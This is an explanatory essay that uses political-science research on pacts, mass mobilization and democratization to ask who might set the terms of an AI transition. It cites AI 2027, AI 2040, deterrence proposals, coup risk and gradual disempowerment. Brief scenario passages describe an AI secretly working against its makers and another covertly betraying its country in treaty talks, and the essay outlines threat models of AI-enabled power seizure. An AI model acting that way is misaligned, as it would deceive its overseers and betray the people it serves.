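# Who would negotiate the founding terms of an AI transition, and whether the public could force its way in

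## Pacts, mass mobilization and the founding terms of an AI transition

In political science, a transition is the interval between one political regime and another, when the old rules for holding power no longer work and nobody has yet settled the new ones. In some countries, a few leaders have ended the transition by striking a bargain among themselves. In others, ordinary people have forced the change through mass mobilization (large-scale collective action such as strikes, protests, boycotts and campaigns). Since the 1980s, scholars have compared these routes and the kind of political order each produces, at first mainly in Latin America and Southern Europe.

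Advanced artificial intelligence could bring a transition of its own. If AI systems come to do much of the work of companies, armies and government offices, control over those systems will be a large part of power, and someone will set the first lasting rules on who controls them. Those rules are the founding terms of an AI transition. A handful of companies and governments might settle them among themselves, or the public might force its way in. The older research names both possibilities and gives some idea of what tends to follow from each.

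### What the parties to a pact exchange

The standard account of the negotiated route comes from Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter's 1986 book on the end of authoritarian rule. In a passage that Encarnación (2003) quotes in *The Legacy of Transitions*, they describe a pact as an explicit agreement in which a few chosen actors redefine the rules for exercising power and give one another "mutual guarantees" that their vital interests will be safe. Each party accepts limits on how it may use its power against the others in return for the same limits on them.

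Karl (1991), in *Getting to Democracy*, argued that powerful groups agree to such pacts because of stalemate. Each group would rather impose its own program but finds that it lacks the strength, so it accepts a system in which no loss is permanent. Karl found four bargains inside most of the large pacts. Soldiers and civilians agree on the army's privileges and on amnesty for past crimes. Politicians agree on how they will compete with each other. Owners and workers agree on property and labor relations. In divided societies, religious or ethnic groups agree on how to live together.

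This literature keeps returning to the example of Venezuela in 1958. A general strike drove out the dictator Marcos Pérez Jiménez in January. At the end of October, Acción Democrática, COPEI and Unión Republicana Democrática signed the *Pact of Punto Fijo* (1958). The three parties promised to resist any coup against whichever of them won the coming election, to share the cabinet, and not to campaign on anything that contradicted a common minimum program. A joint commission would hear complaints. Karl showed in *Petroleum and Political Pacts* (1982) that groups other than the parties also received guarantees. The armed forces got better equipment and pay, and an implicit promise that nobody would ask about their part in the dictatorship. The Church got larger subsidies and more independence from the state. Business got protection from expropriation, and foreign oil companies kept their place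 in the industry. The parties themselves got access to ministries, state jobs and contracts, whoever won.

The Communist Party got nothing, although it had played a leading role in the resistance. Three party leaders and an industrialist had met in New York in late 1957, before the dictator fell, and agreed to deny it an equal share. Helping to bring down the regime therefore did not secure the party a place in the negotiations that followed. Karl argues that the new order accommodated newly organized groups only so far as this did not threaten those strong enough to reverse the transition: the military, foreign and local capital, and the United States government.

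O'Donnell and Schmitter thought pacts were desirable where possible because they make a workable democracy more likely. They also warned that the established groups that negotiate pacts tend to limit competition, escape accountability to the wider public and control which issues come up. The political scientist Adam Przeworski, whom Encarnación also quotes, feared that pacts would become "cartels of incumbents against contenders". In Venezuela's 1958 election, voters could freely choose a president, but the candidates had all already signed the same economic program.

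### Karl's four modes of transition

A pact is one of four modes of transition in a scheme that Karl published in 1990. The scheme combines two axes, one running from elite-led to mass-led transitions and the other from compromise to force.

| | By compromise | By force |
|---|---|---|
| **Elites lead** | Pact (Venezuela, 1958) | Imposition (Poland, 1981) |
| **Masses lead** | Reform (Guatemala, 1944–54) | Revolution (Cuba, 1959) |

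In an imposition, one actor sets the terms without a bargain, by force or overwhelming advantage. In 1981, Poland's military government broke off its dealings with the independent trade union Solidarity and declared martial law. This was a step back toward dictatorship, which makes it an awkward example of a transition but a clear one of imposition. In a reform, pressure from below changes the rules without large-scale violence by those who want the change. Guatemalans forced out a dictator in 1944 and elected two reforming governments, the second of which fell to a US-backed coup in 1954. In Cuba, a guerrilla movement with wide popular support overthrew the old regime outright.

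Countries can move from one type of transition to another. In Karl's account, Poland began with reform, moved toward a pact as Solidarity rose, and then shifted to imposition. It returned to a pact in 1989, when the government and the union agreed on restricted elections, and moved on to reform once those elections had produced a government committed to change. Mainwaring (1989), in *Transitions to Democracy and Democratic Consolidation*, objected more fundamentally to the field's habit of classifying events by who leads them. Most transitions begin with a split inside the regime, but unions, peasant groups, neighborhood associations and churches then widen it, and leaders on both sides compete for their support. Anyone who studies only the negotiators will miss why they are negotiating. In Venezuela, for example, the strike and the crowds came before the pact.

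Karl hypothesized that each mode of transition leads to a different result. An imposed transition tends toward a conservative democracy, in which the dominant power keeps so many privileges that later governments can change little. A pact tends toward a corporatist democracy, in which organized interests such as employers' associations and unions settle policy with the state. Mass pressure tends toward open competition and majority rule. These hypotheses have to be checked against the historical record.

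The categories need some broadening to apply to AI. A pact would be an agreement among leading companies and one or more governments. In an imposition, a company or state with a system that no rival could match might simply announce its conditions, without needing soldiers. Reform would come through elections, strikes and legislation. Revolution has no obvious counterpart except an uprising that seized the data centers.

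### The terms and the parties

Founding terms for AI fall into five kinds. The clause under each is an illustration of the kind of rule at stake.

1. Who may build advanced AI. A law could require a license for any training run (the long computation that produces a model) above a stated size.
2. Who owns it. A government could take a fixed share of the stock of every company that holds such a license.
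3. Who oversees it. A public inspectorate could have the right to test each model before release and to block the release if the model fails.
4. Who shares the gains. A levy on AI profits could pay for an equal yearly dividend to every resident.
5. How the terms can change. The licensing law could lapse after five years unless the legislature renews it. A clause with the opposite effect would use preemption, a national law's power to block or override the laws of states or localities, to stop any state from writing stricter rules of its own.

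As with the bargains in Karl's pacts, these terms affect one another. A rule requiring an expensive license to build AI also settles much of the question of ownership, because only rich companies can afford the license. The rule on amendment deserves more attention than it is likely to get. A party that loses on the other four points but wins an easy route to amendment has lost much less than it seems, because it can try to change those terms later.

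Six kinds of party have a stake in an AI transition. Each one's leverage is what it can withhold or disrupt that others need, which is why they must take its demands into account. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and they can withhold both the models and the knowledge of how to make them. Compute holders are the companies or states that control the chips, data centers or power on which advanced AI runs. Google is both a developer and a compute holder. Governments make law, grant permits, buy AI systems and command the police and the army, so they negotiate for their own interests and also enforce the outcome. Unions organize employees and can call them out on strike. Voters can remove officeholders and, in some places, decide a question directly by ballot. Protest movements, which hold no office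 and sign no contracts, can make it slower, more expensive or more embarrassing for others to proceed.

### Where the comparison is weak

O'Donnell, Schmitter and Karl studied exits from dictatorship, as do most of their successors. *Preconditions for pacted transitions from authoritarian rule* draws on forty-five attempts at a pact since 1974, chosen as political crises in which the talks generally concerned the terms on which the rulers would leave. Much AI development, by contrast, takes place in democracies whose public already votes. Those voters have a way in that Venezuelans lacked under Pérez Jiménez. The usual excuse for a closed bargain also no longer applies. People could forgive politicians for meeting in private when the alternative was another decade of military rule, but it is much less clear what would justify the same secrecy between an elected government and a software company.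 Even so, the vote does not guarantee the public a say. Karl insisted that elections do not strike the bargain, because the parties settle important rules before anyone goes to the polls. That could happen in an established democracy too, if the candidates never differ on the terms of an AI transition.

Another mismatch is that the generals in these studies were losing power and wanted guarantees for their retirement, while frontier developers and compute holders are gaining it. Karl's stalemate depends on each side concluding that it cannot win outright. A company or state that expects to be far stronger in two years has a reason to delay bargaining that an outgoing junta did not have. This seems the most serious mismatch because it affects the motive for making a pact at all.

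In O'Donnell and Schmitter's account, a transition begins when one regime breaks up and ends when another is installed. An AI transition may have neither a clear beginning nor a clear end. Its terms may arrive as many partial deals (a supply contract, a state law, a court settlement, an export rule), with no founding moment to protest against. The historical cases were also partly piecemeal. Karl described democracy as coming "on the installment plan", without a grand design, and Venezuela's settlement consisted of several documents and some unwritten promises. Schmitter recalled in a later retrospective, *Reflections on 'Transitology'*, how actors choose in a hurry and with poor information, and how their improvised arrangements pile up and become precedents. Piecemeal terms can therefore be founding terms, though they may not be very sturdy. Karl suspected that the democracies least likely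 to last were those in which imposition, pact and mass action mixed with none of them dominant.

Schmitter conceded that he and O'Donnell had taken the country for granted as the unit of transition, and that no democratic procedure can settle who belongs to it, since someone must first decide who gets to vote. A national pact on AI would bind one country's public, but the models, chips and job losses would cross borders. People outside the countries where the companies are based would live under terms they had no part in making, however democratic the process was in those countries.

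Scholars disagree about how much the mode of transition explains. Munck and Leff (1997), in *Modes of Transition and Democratization*, judged attempts to trace its effects on the survival of democracy inconclusive. Encarnación argued from Spain, where nearly every step out of Franco's dictatorship rested on a pact, that a negotiated transition can lead to a healthy democracy if the bargain includes a wide range of political groups and the parties that strike it have deep roots among ordinary people. Schmitter warned that anyone who simply extrapolates from earlier transitions to later ones is likely to make serious errors. If he is right, extrapolating from Portugal to an AI company is even riskier than extrapolating from Portugal to Poland. Earlier transitions can suggest what to look for in an AI settlement, but we can't use them to estimate the odds of a particular outcome.

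### Three positions and four questions

There are three competing views on who will set the terms of an AI transition. The first is that a few developers and governments will set them, and should, because only they can carry out what they promise. The second is that the public will lose the means to force its way in as AI takes over the work that people could once refuse to do. The third is that the public can influence the terms through ordinary democratic politics, including elections, legislatures, courts and local permits.

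They differ first on who must be bargained with. The list is short if only control of models and chips matters, but it is longer, and the people on it have less in common, if a data center also needs a town's consent and a laboratory needs its staff.

A second disagreement is over what the public can withhold. The traditional answer is labor, the form of leverage AI most directly threatens. The public could also withhold votes, permits, purchases and public order, and they won't necessarily lose their value at the same rate or at the same time.

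It is unclear whether the terms would improve if the public had leverage and used it to force its way into the negotiations. Public pressure might win a share of the gains that no insider would have offered. It might also frighten the strongest parties into imposing terms while they still can, or break up an agreement on safety that was hard to reach.

The last question is whether the terms harden, meaning they become too costly, or legally or physically too difficult, to change. Karl feared such a "freezing" in democracies that began from above, where the guarantees that made the transition possible later stood in the way of a fairer order. If the terms don't harden, the original parties or newcomers can renegotiate them through law, contract or pressure. A group that misses the first bargain can hope to do better in the next one if renegotiation remains easy, but its exclusion may be permanent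 if the terms harden early.

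## The view that a few developers and governments will settle the terms, and should

This position combines a forecast with a recommendation. The forecast is that frontier developers and governments will bargain over the founding terms among themselves, because they control the models, the chips and the law. The recommendation is that they should, because a wider negotiation would take too long or produce promises that nobody could keep. The two claims need separate support, since a person can accept either one without the other.

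The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has written one scenario as a forecast and another as a recommendation. The forecast, *AI 2027* (2025), has an ending in which a small committee controls the most powerful AI in the world. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *AI 2040* (2026), whose writers include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is a plan for an international deal and describes itself as "a recommendation, not a prediction".

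### The argument from pacts

Much of the reasoning behind the recommendation is older than AI. In *To Craft Democracies* (1990), Di Palma argued that politicians could build a democracy even in a country without the wealth and tolerant habits that scholars thought democracy required, if they chose the right rules and allies. Di Palma thought this was difficult because a country leaving dictatorship needs the cooperation of people who do not want democracy, or do not want it yet. Officers and business owners expect to lose from the change. The left suspects that the old rulers will stay in power under new names. Each side can block the other, and neither has much reason to trust the other's promises.

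A small number of negotiators helps because a promise is worth more when the person making it can deliver a following. Di Palma's examples are party and union leaders who could bring their side along. As Italy's Fascist government fell, the leaders of the Communist Party persuaded their members to join a wartime unity government with monarchists who had worked with the Fascists. In Poland in early 1989, only a secure Solidarity could bring its scattered followers along, so it could offer the government wage restraint in exchange for recognition as a union and a political movement.

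The negotiators offer each other protection. Di Palma called the principle *garantismo*, meaning that nobody who follows the rules can lose everything. Proportional elections give small parties seats, and a constitutional court or strong regional governments keep a majority from controlling every institution. Di Palma wrote, "The outcomes are uncertain; the rules cannot be uncertain." The parties accept that they may lose a given vote because they know how the next one will work.

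Fair procedures are not enough for an army or a business class, which also wants to know that it will survive. Di Palma would therefore leave recruitment and promotion to the armed forces, punish guilty individuals but not the officer corps as a whole, and avoid expropriating industry. These guarantees may have to come before labor's demands because an army can stop a transition. Workers would limit their wage demands in return for the right to organize and to strike, and a part in writing the constitution. Di Palma expected them to accept because workers, unlike owners, cannot secure a share of the profits without political organization.

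The cautionary case was Portugal, where soldiers overthrew the dictatorship in 1974. Radical officers and the Communist Party then pushed through nationalizations and land redistribution while military councils supervised the elected politicians. The democratic parties, especially the Socialists, resisted, and the radical project collapsed after about two years. Di Palma argues that the radicals failed because they tried to make their reforms permanent before giving anyone else a reason to accept the new order.

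Di Palma did not accept the further argument that leaving some groups out makes agreement easier because the remaining parties have less to fear from losing. Venezuela's party leaders acted on this idea in 1958 when they shut out the Communists. He thought a truce might briefly restrain strikes and demonstrations while the armed sides stood down, but after that he wanted parties to organize freely and elections to come early. He warned that groups left outside the pact learn that disruption is "the most valuable weapon in their political arsenal". So his position only partly supports the recommendation. A few people may negotiate, but they should do so quickly and agree on rules that let everyone else in.

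### Why AI might suit a small table

The AI version of this argument starts from how few organizations could break an agreement. In *AI 2027*, one American company has a fifth of the world's AI computing power, all American companies together have 70 percent, and China has 10 percent. These figures are fictional, but the argument depends only on computing power being concentrated in roughly this way. If a dozen organizations own the chips for the largest training runs, a limit on training that binds them covers nearly everyone able to do such runs. Their leaders can also deliver what they promise. A union leader has to persuade thousands of members to limit their wage demands, whereas a chief executive can order a training run stopped. Each side can check that the other is complying, because large data centers are hard to hide and inspectors can see whether the chips are running.

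Defenders of closed talks can also argue that negotiators need privacy. If a government explains how it would detect a secret data center, others can use that information to hide one, and a company can hardly describe a dangerous capability in public without drawing attention to it. This seems the weakest part of their case, because it justifies hiding some technical facts but not the terms. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders can check their work.

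A better argument is that time is short and legislatures are slow. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task) would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did not act. In *AI 2027*, a presidential candidate demands that Congress control the most powerful AI, and the vice president answers that Congress would be much too slow. But the AI Futures Project wants a deal that would delay superintelligence until 2040, leaving ten more years for elections, hearings and treaties. An emergency might excuse negotiating the first agreement in private, but it is much harder to see how it could excuse letting the same few people write all the later ones.

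### Who gets a seat

Proposals and scenarios differ widely over who the few would be. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, they are Americans, and the bargaining starts when a whistleblower reveals that the leading company's newest AI may be working against its makers. Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials, which votes 6–4 to slow down. The president then shuts down the projects of the five trailing companies and sells most of their computing power to the leader. The trailing companies' chief executives agree in return for concessions, including a place in the merged project. The committee ends up with five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president.

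The committee's members protect themselves from one another much as parties to a pact do. Nobody can change the AI's goals without the whole committee's approval. Each member can read records of the others' conversations with the AI, so that none can use it to plot against the rest. Public anger helped force the slowdown, but the public has no seat on the committee. Before the 2028 election, the members agree to give both major parties equal use of the AI, partly on principle and partly because a member might otherwise go to the press. The writers leave open whether the committee ever gives up its power, and they do not recommend the arrangement.

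Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give states the main role, and their scheme could operate without any meeting. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They describe a standoff in which a state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They call it "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. According to the center's AI Safety Newsletter, rivals have a motive to attack a superintelligence project, perhaps by hacking it, because the state building it could threaten them if it keeps control of the superintelligence and would endanger everyone if it loses control.

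In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja answered critics of AI deterrence in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They restated the forecast that any superpower would act to stop a rival from turning a lead in AI into an unbeatable advantage, and called for measures to stabilize the standoff. In their account, the parties that count are the states able to carry out an attack. Companies matter as possible targets, and voters have no particular role. Deterrence is not itself a pact, since it requires no promises, but it might create the stalemate that Karl thought a pact required, because a state that knows it cannot win outright has a reason to negotiate.

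Some proposals would centralize AI development under official control. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a single project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual work, have a board of technical experts with power from Congress to approve or block the training of new models. Both technical staff and managers could trigger an emergency pause. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) covers four arrangements, including two modeled on the nuclear inspectorate and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Another is a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. This partnership would include more countries than a purely American project, but it would leave out China, and rules that China has not accepted would not slow its AI development.

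*AI 2040* would include the most parties in the negotiations. Axios reported that it calls for a deal among all major world powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, with companies in several countries moving ahead slowly and in the open. Governments would be able to see how companies use their chips, and each superpower could destroy the other's computing capacity but would lose its own by doing so. *AI 2040* predicts strong opposition from the leading AI companies, since the deal would deny them power they would otherwise gain. Frontier developers would probably have a large say in any real bargain, but governments may have to overrule them to carry out this plan.

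The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) pointed out that the plan contains almost no procedure for these governments to make decisions. In the scenario's example, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning after release, which alarms American regulators but not Chinese ones. The two presidents threaten and yell at each other until both agree to a ban. As a general rule, governments would ban whatever "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" considers unsafe. Kokotajlo replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design, and that even the loose version would be a significant improvement on the status quo. He may be right about the improvement, but the plan has little procedure compared with Di Palma's pacts, where the parties could live with uncertain outcomes only because they had settled the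 rules.

### The developers' offer to everyone else

These designs mostly concern control, but developers have also drafted terms for sharing the gains, which the political economist Andrew Hall examined in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026). OpenAI's industrial policy paper of April 2026 suggests a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a national public wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) that AI companies would help start, and a robot tax. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has compared the paper's ambition to that of the Progressive Era and the New Deal. Anthropic's policy paper of October 2025 floats sovereign wealth funds, taxes on computing power, and a program for workers who lose their jobs to automation, modeled on US aid for those who lose theirs to foreign trade.

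Hall took this work seriously but argued that it cannot prevent a populist revolt. Major social settlements in the United States have come out of conflict. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal under pressure from sit-down strikes, Huey Long and the Townsend movement, and under the threat that something more radical would follow if they failed. Hall compared the companies' proposals to a settlement offer in a negotiation that has not yet begun. People may take the offer and ask for more, or reject it because of who wrote it. Once layoffs begin, he expects demands for bans on AI in particular sectors, a requirement that workers consent to automation, far heavier taxes, and action against the largest AI companies.

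The New Deal fits the forecast better than Hall's conclusion might suggest. A small group of advisers wrote the terms, but outside pressure made them do it and pushed them further than they might otherwise have gone. If AI follows the same pattern, insiders will draft the settlement, but OpenAI and Anthropic have probably drafted their versions too early and offered too little.

Hall also guesses that the pressure would come after unemployment rose by two percentage points and a clear public story emerged that AI was to blame, though he admits the guess is arbitrary. Recent estimates suggest that each extra point of unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party by about one point, and a loss of two points would have been enough to defeat Donald Trump in 2024. Those estimates come mostly from ordinary downturns, though, and may not hold if jobs disappear while the economy booms.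 When Hall wrote in May 2026, the moment seemed some way off. In a Fox News poll the month before, at most 1 percent of respondents named AI as the country's most important issue. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, economists expected unemployment of only 6 percent in 2030 even if AI advanced rapidly.

In the meantime, Hall proposes that the companies publish data on how AI is affecting work and commit to a profit share that takes effect only if measured unemployment passes a certain level. This is closer to a pact than what the policy papers propose. The companies would bind themselves before they knew whether they would have to pay, and the people affected could negotiate later with good information. The plan would depend on identifying which job losses AI had caused, and Hall concedes that nobody can yet do this precisely.

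### When one party does not need a bargain

All of this assumes that no single party can get its way alone. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that advanced AI could make coups easier, because people who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials willing to obey them. AI systems that did the same work might be loyal to one person or a handful. A president or the head of a company could then impose terms instead of negotiating a pact. Even in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the president can choose between making a deal with China and trying to win outright, and at first he chooses the second.

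Between states, the obvious reply is deterrence, since rivals would sabotage a bid for dominance before it succeeded. One objection, raised in the discussion beneath *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, is that nuclear deterrence works partly because each side knows the other's radar can detect a launch, whereas no instrument can show that a rival is about to pull decisively ahead in AI. Governments would have to rely on experts who disagree, and might strike too late or for some unrelated reason.

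A foreign threat also does little to prevent a seizure of power at home. China might sabotage an American project that endangered China, but it would have no particular reason to protect American voters from their own president. Inside a country, the safeguards would have to be something like the Oversight Committee's shared records, or the spread of frontier AI across more companies that *AI 2040* recommends. The parties would have to adopt either safeguard while they are still roughly equal. Kokotajlo observed that a party that is falling behind has more reason to want a deal than the one in the lead. But the leader has to sign too, so the forecast of a bargain looks sound only while the strongest parties are close enough in strength to fear one another.

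### What the signatories keep for themselves

If they do bargain, the people who write the terms can be expected to look after themselves first, and Di Palma did not deny it. He accepted that a cautious pact does great social harm in a very unequal society, especially when it demands sacrifices from ordinary people and the authorities do nothing to help them organize politically in return. His defense was that only democratic rules leave the losers a way to win later.

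A commenter on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objected that for any plan to handle the dangers of AI without concentrating power, there is another that is identical except that the people who carry it out keep the power. The commenter expected them to prefer the second plan. The essay gives privacy as an example. Under *AI 2040*, some people could use AI without the provider keeping any record of what they asked. The plan would cap this protected use at the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips worldwide, compared with 100 billion for unprotected use. The US and Chinese governments could drop even that small allowance and leave the rest of the deal intact.

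Kokotajlo answered that the plan would still work with a much larger private share, and asked which rival plan had a better way to stop governments from becoming authoritarian. Another reply in the discussion was that concentration of power comes in degrees, and that a consortium of governments, some of them democracies, is far less bad than a single dictator. That is a fair point against imposition, but it does not explain why the consortium's members would protect anyone outside it.

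*AI 2027* describes an extreme case in which the United States and China let their AI systems steer treaty talks, and the Chinese system secretly trades away its country's interests for a share of the resources in space.

Whether Di Palma's defense carries over to AI depends on what the people excluded from the negotiations get in exchange. The workers in his account gave up wages but gained political power, which they could later use to ask for those wages. By contrast, the measures Hall lists from the OpenAI and Anthropic papers would give ordinary people income and leisure, but none would give workers or voters a say in who builds advanced AI or how the terms can change.

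## The view that the public will lose the means to force its way in

The workers in Di Palma's account could trade wage restraint for political rights because employers and governments needed them back at work. On the pessimistic view of an AI transition, that need will disappear. If AI does the work, generates the profits that governments tax and monitors the streets, a strike or a riot would do little harm to the strongest parties, and they would have no reason to let the public into the negotiations or to keep their earlier promises to it.

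This view rests on a theory older than AI, which holds that rulers granted schools, courts and votes because they depended on large numbers of people to work, pay taxes and fight. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea from the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence pushed states toward more inclusive institutions. The paper adds that AI could reverse the process because companies and governments that replace people with AI will outcompete those that don't, even without a coup or an AI rebellion.

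### Workers, taxpayers and soldiers

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep an economy or a state roughly in line with what they want. People do this deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy. They also do it without intending to, because a state that cannot run without its people has to keep them alive, trained and fairly cooperative, whatever its constitution says. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this unintended influence may be the larger one, and that we overlook it because no society has ever lacked it.

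Labor is the most obvious source of leverage that the public could lose. Wages and other pay have made up about 60 percent of US national income for more than a century, through several waves of automation. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others, but AI may come to do nearly all mental work. Workers could then no longer gain leverage by withholding their labor, and as their wages fell, they would also lose much of their power as customers.

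Governments also rely on workers for tax revenue. Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, puts taxes on employment at just over 67 percent of government revenue in the United States in 2024 and 46 percent in Britain. A government could replace lost employment taxes by taxing AI companies, but it would then have to worry about what a few companies wanted. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, imagines a problem that even a determined tax office might not solve. A rich family owns a car factory, sells the cars and spends the profit on food, cooks and gardeners, and the state taxes it at each step. If the family converts the factory to make robots that farm its land and run its house, it no longer buys or sells anything that the state can tax.

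According to Kulveit and colleagues, soldiers and police restrain a government because they can refuse orders and because the government cannot treat the population they come from too badly. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken both restraints. Some of this has begun. Carvalho cites research showing that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after unrest and that the purchases helped to suppress it.

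*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI with bronze and iron in the ancient world. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of charioteers could fight with it, and that elite ruled. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and power spread. Drago and Laine argue that AI is closer to bronze, because it takes enormous capital to build and few will control it. They say that powerful organizations invest in ordinary people because people earn them money and can threaten their hold on power. A government that gains nothing from educated workers, for example, has little reason to pay for schools, even though parents may still want human teachers.

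These writers do not all make the same claim. Drago and Laine describe what they expect by default. Carvalho explores a tail risk, a very bad outcome that is possible but not the most likely. Kulveit and colleagues think power could slip from all human beings, including the rich, to AI systems, and that extinction could follow. To change who sets the founding terms, it would be enough for most people to lose their leverage. Carvalho argues that this could happen even if AI were cheap and no company monopolized it, because people with capital would no longer need people without it. By contrast, a feudal lord, though brutal, needed a steward, a blacksmith and peasants to grow food.

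Rose Hadshar, one of the three researchers who warned of AI-assisted coups, has described what the loss might look like in a country that still holds elections. In an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025, she imagined a future United States in which small groups inside the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by technology companies, so every candidate approves of what the companies are doing. Nobody has a job, so the candidates compete over who will hand out the most, and voters go along because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Voters in this scenario would have the same kind of choice at every election that the pact left Venezuelans in 1958.

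### Why rulers under threat share power and not just money

Whether such a future is plausible depends on why rulers made concessions in the past. The standard economic answer comes from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), they concluded that nineteenth-century elites gave more people the vote, even though the new voters would use it to tax them, because they feared losing more in a revolution.

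Their model has a rich elite that holds power and a poor majority that does not. In most years the poor cannot revolt, perhaps because they are badly organized, but in some years, after a slump or a lost war, they can. A revolution destroys part of the country's wealth and leaves the elite with nothing, so in those years the elite tries to prevent one. It can tax itself and give the money to the poor, or it can extend the vote, which the model treats as permanent.

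Handing over money looks better for the elite than extending the vote, since the elite keeps power and can stop paying when the danger has passed. Because the poor know this, they have no reason to believe a promise of future payments, and one year's money is not enough to make them give up a revolution. The elite makes the laws, so no law can hold it to its promise once the threat has passed. This is known as the commitment problem, in which a bargain that would leave both sides better off fails because one of them will later be free to break it. Extending the vote solves the problem by letting the majority set the tax itself, in quiet years as well as dangerous ones.

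The difference in value can be written down. Let T be the yearly transfer to the poor, β the weight they give to next year compared with this one, and q the chance that revolt is possible in any later year. The vote brings T every year, which is worth T / (1 − β) today. A promise brings T now, but afterwards only in dangerous years, so it is worth less by

β(1 − q)T / (1 − β).

In an invented example, T is 10 and β is 0.9, so the transfers that come with the vote are worth 100, and a revolution would gain the poor 50. If revolt is possible in one year out of ten, the promise is worth only 19, so the elite must give the poor the vote to prevent a revolution. If revolt is possible in nine years out of ten, the promise is worth 91, and the elite can prevent a revolution without giving up power.

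So a public that is constantly dangerous may get money but no vote, while one that is dangerous only occasionally may get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this odd result to explain Germany, which had Europe's largest left-wing party and a strong labor movement. Its rulers built a welfare state in the nineteenth century but denied parliament real power, including the power to appoint ministers. Britain and France had weaker labor movements and extended the vote.

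Acemoglu and Robinson's British evidence is mainly about timing and motive. Earl Grey, introducing the reform that became law in 1832, told Parliament that its principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The reform of 1867 followed a sharp downturn and riots in Hyde Park, and raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. The threat could also come from abroad. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* recounts that rulers in Denmark, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands brought in democratic reforms after the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class also played a part, especially in votes for women. Their theory predicts that reform will follow riots, but a party looking for new voters might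 have acted at the same moment.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024) works through a simplified version of the model in which the elite and the masses can solve the commitment problem by signing an agreement that binds them both. Both sides end up richer, and the elite never extends the vote. Hadshar suggests that AI systems might one day enforce deals in perpetuity. If they could, a company might guarantee the public a permanent share of its profits, and people who could rely on the money would lose their best argument for a share of control.

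In the model, AI could make revolt either more or less likely. Greater inequality makes revolution more attractive to the poor. Acemoglu and Robinson also note that rebels can take land and machines more easily than skills, so an economy made of data centers and robots might be more worth seizing than one made of trained professionals. But Kulveit and colleagues expect a state with advanced AI to detect unrest and shut it down before it grows. If that last effect dominates, q falls toward zero and the elite never has to concede anything again. Until then, the model implies that a public expecting to lose its leverage soon should refuse money and hold out for a permanent concession, because the elite will have little reason to keep its promises once the threat of revolt is gone.

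### A strike before and after automation

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the majority threatens to take over the economy. A strike only stops the economy, and automation's effect on a strike is easier to calculate. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

Output is 100 a year. Workers demand something that would cost the rulers 12 a year. If the rulers refuse, the workers strike, and the strike succeeds with probability 0.3. A successful strike stops all the output that needs human labor, and the rulers bear the whole loss.

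| Share of output that needs human labor | Expected loss from refusing | Cost of conceding | Rulers' choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.3 × 60 = 18 | 12 | Concede |
| 40% | 0.3 × 40 = 12 | 12 | Indifferent |
| 20% | 0.3 × 20 = 6 | 12 | Refuse |

The workers in the last row are as angry, as united and as likely to win as those in the first, but they can stop less by striking.

Suppose the rulers concede when 60 percent of output needs human labor, promising to pay 12 every year. A decade later, only 20 percent of output needs it. Keeping the promise still costs 12, while breaking it brings an expected loss of 6, so rulers who look only at these sums stop paying. Workers who see automation coming can predict, while they are still strong, that the rulers will stop paying once that strength fades.

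They might therefore ask for shares that pay 12 a year. To take the shares back, the rulers would have to defy the courts and frighten other investors, which might cost them 15. That is more than they would save, so they would leave the shares alone even when a strike no longer worried them. A vote gives similar protection if politicians who broke the promise would lose the next election, and so does a seat on a board with a veto over changes to the terms. Handing over shares is also close to paying everything at once. *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* explains that the commitment problem arises only when the elite cannot pay enough in a single period and the threat may fade before the elite has finished paying.

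None of these protections is absolute. The figure of 15 depends on there being judges and investors whom the rulers cannot ignore. If the rulers could replace the judges and no longer needed outside money, the figure might also fall below 12, and the shares would fail as the promise did.

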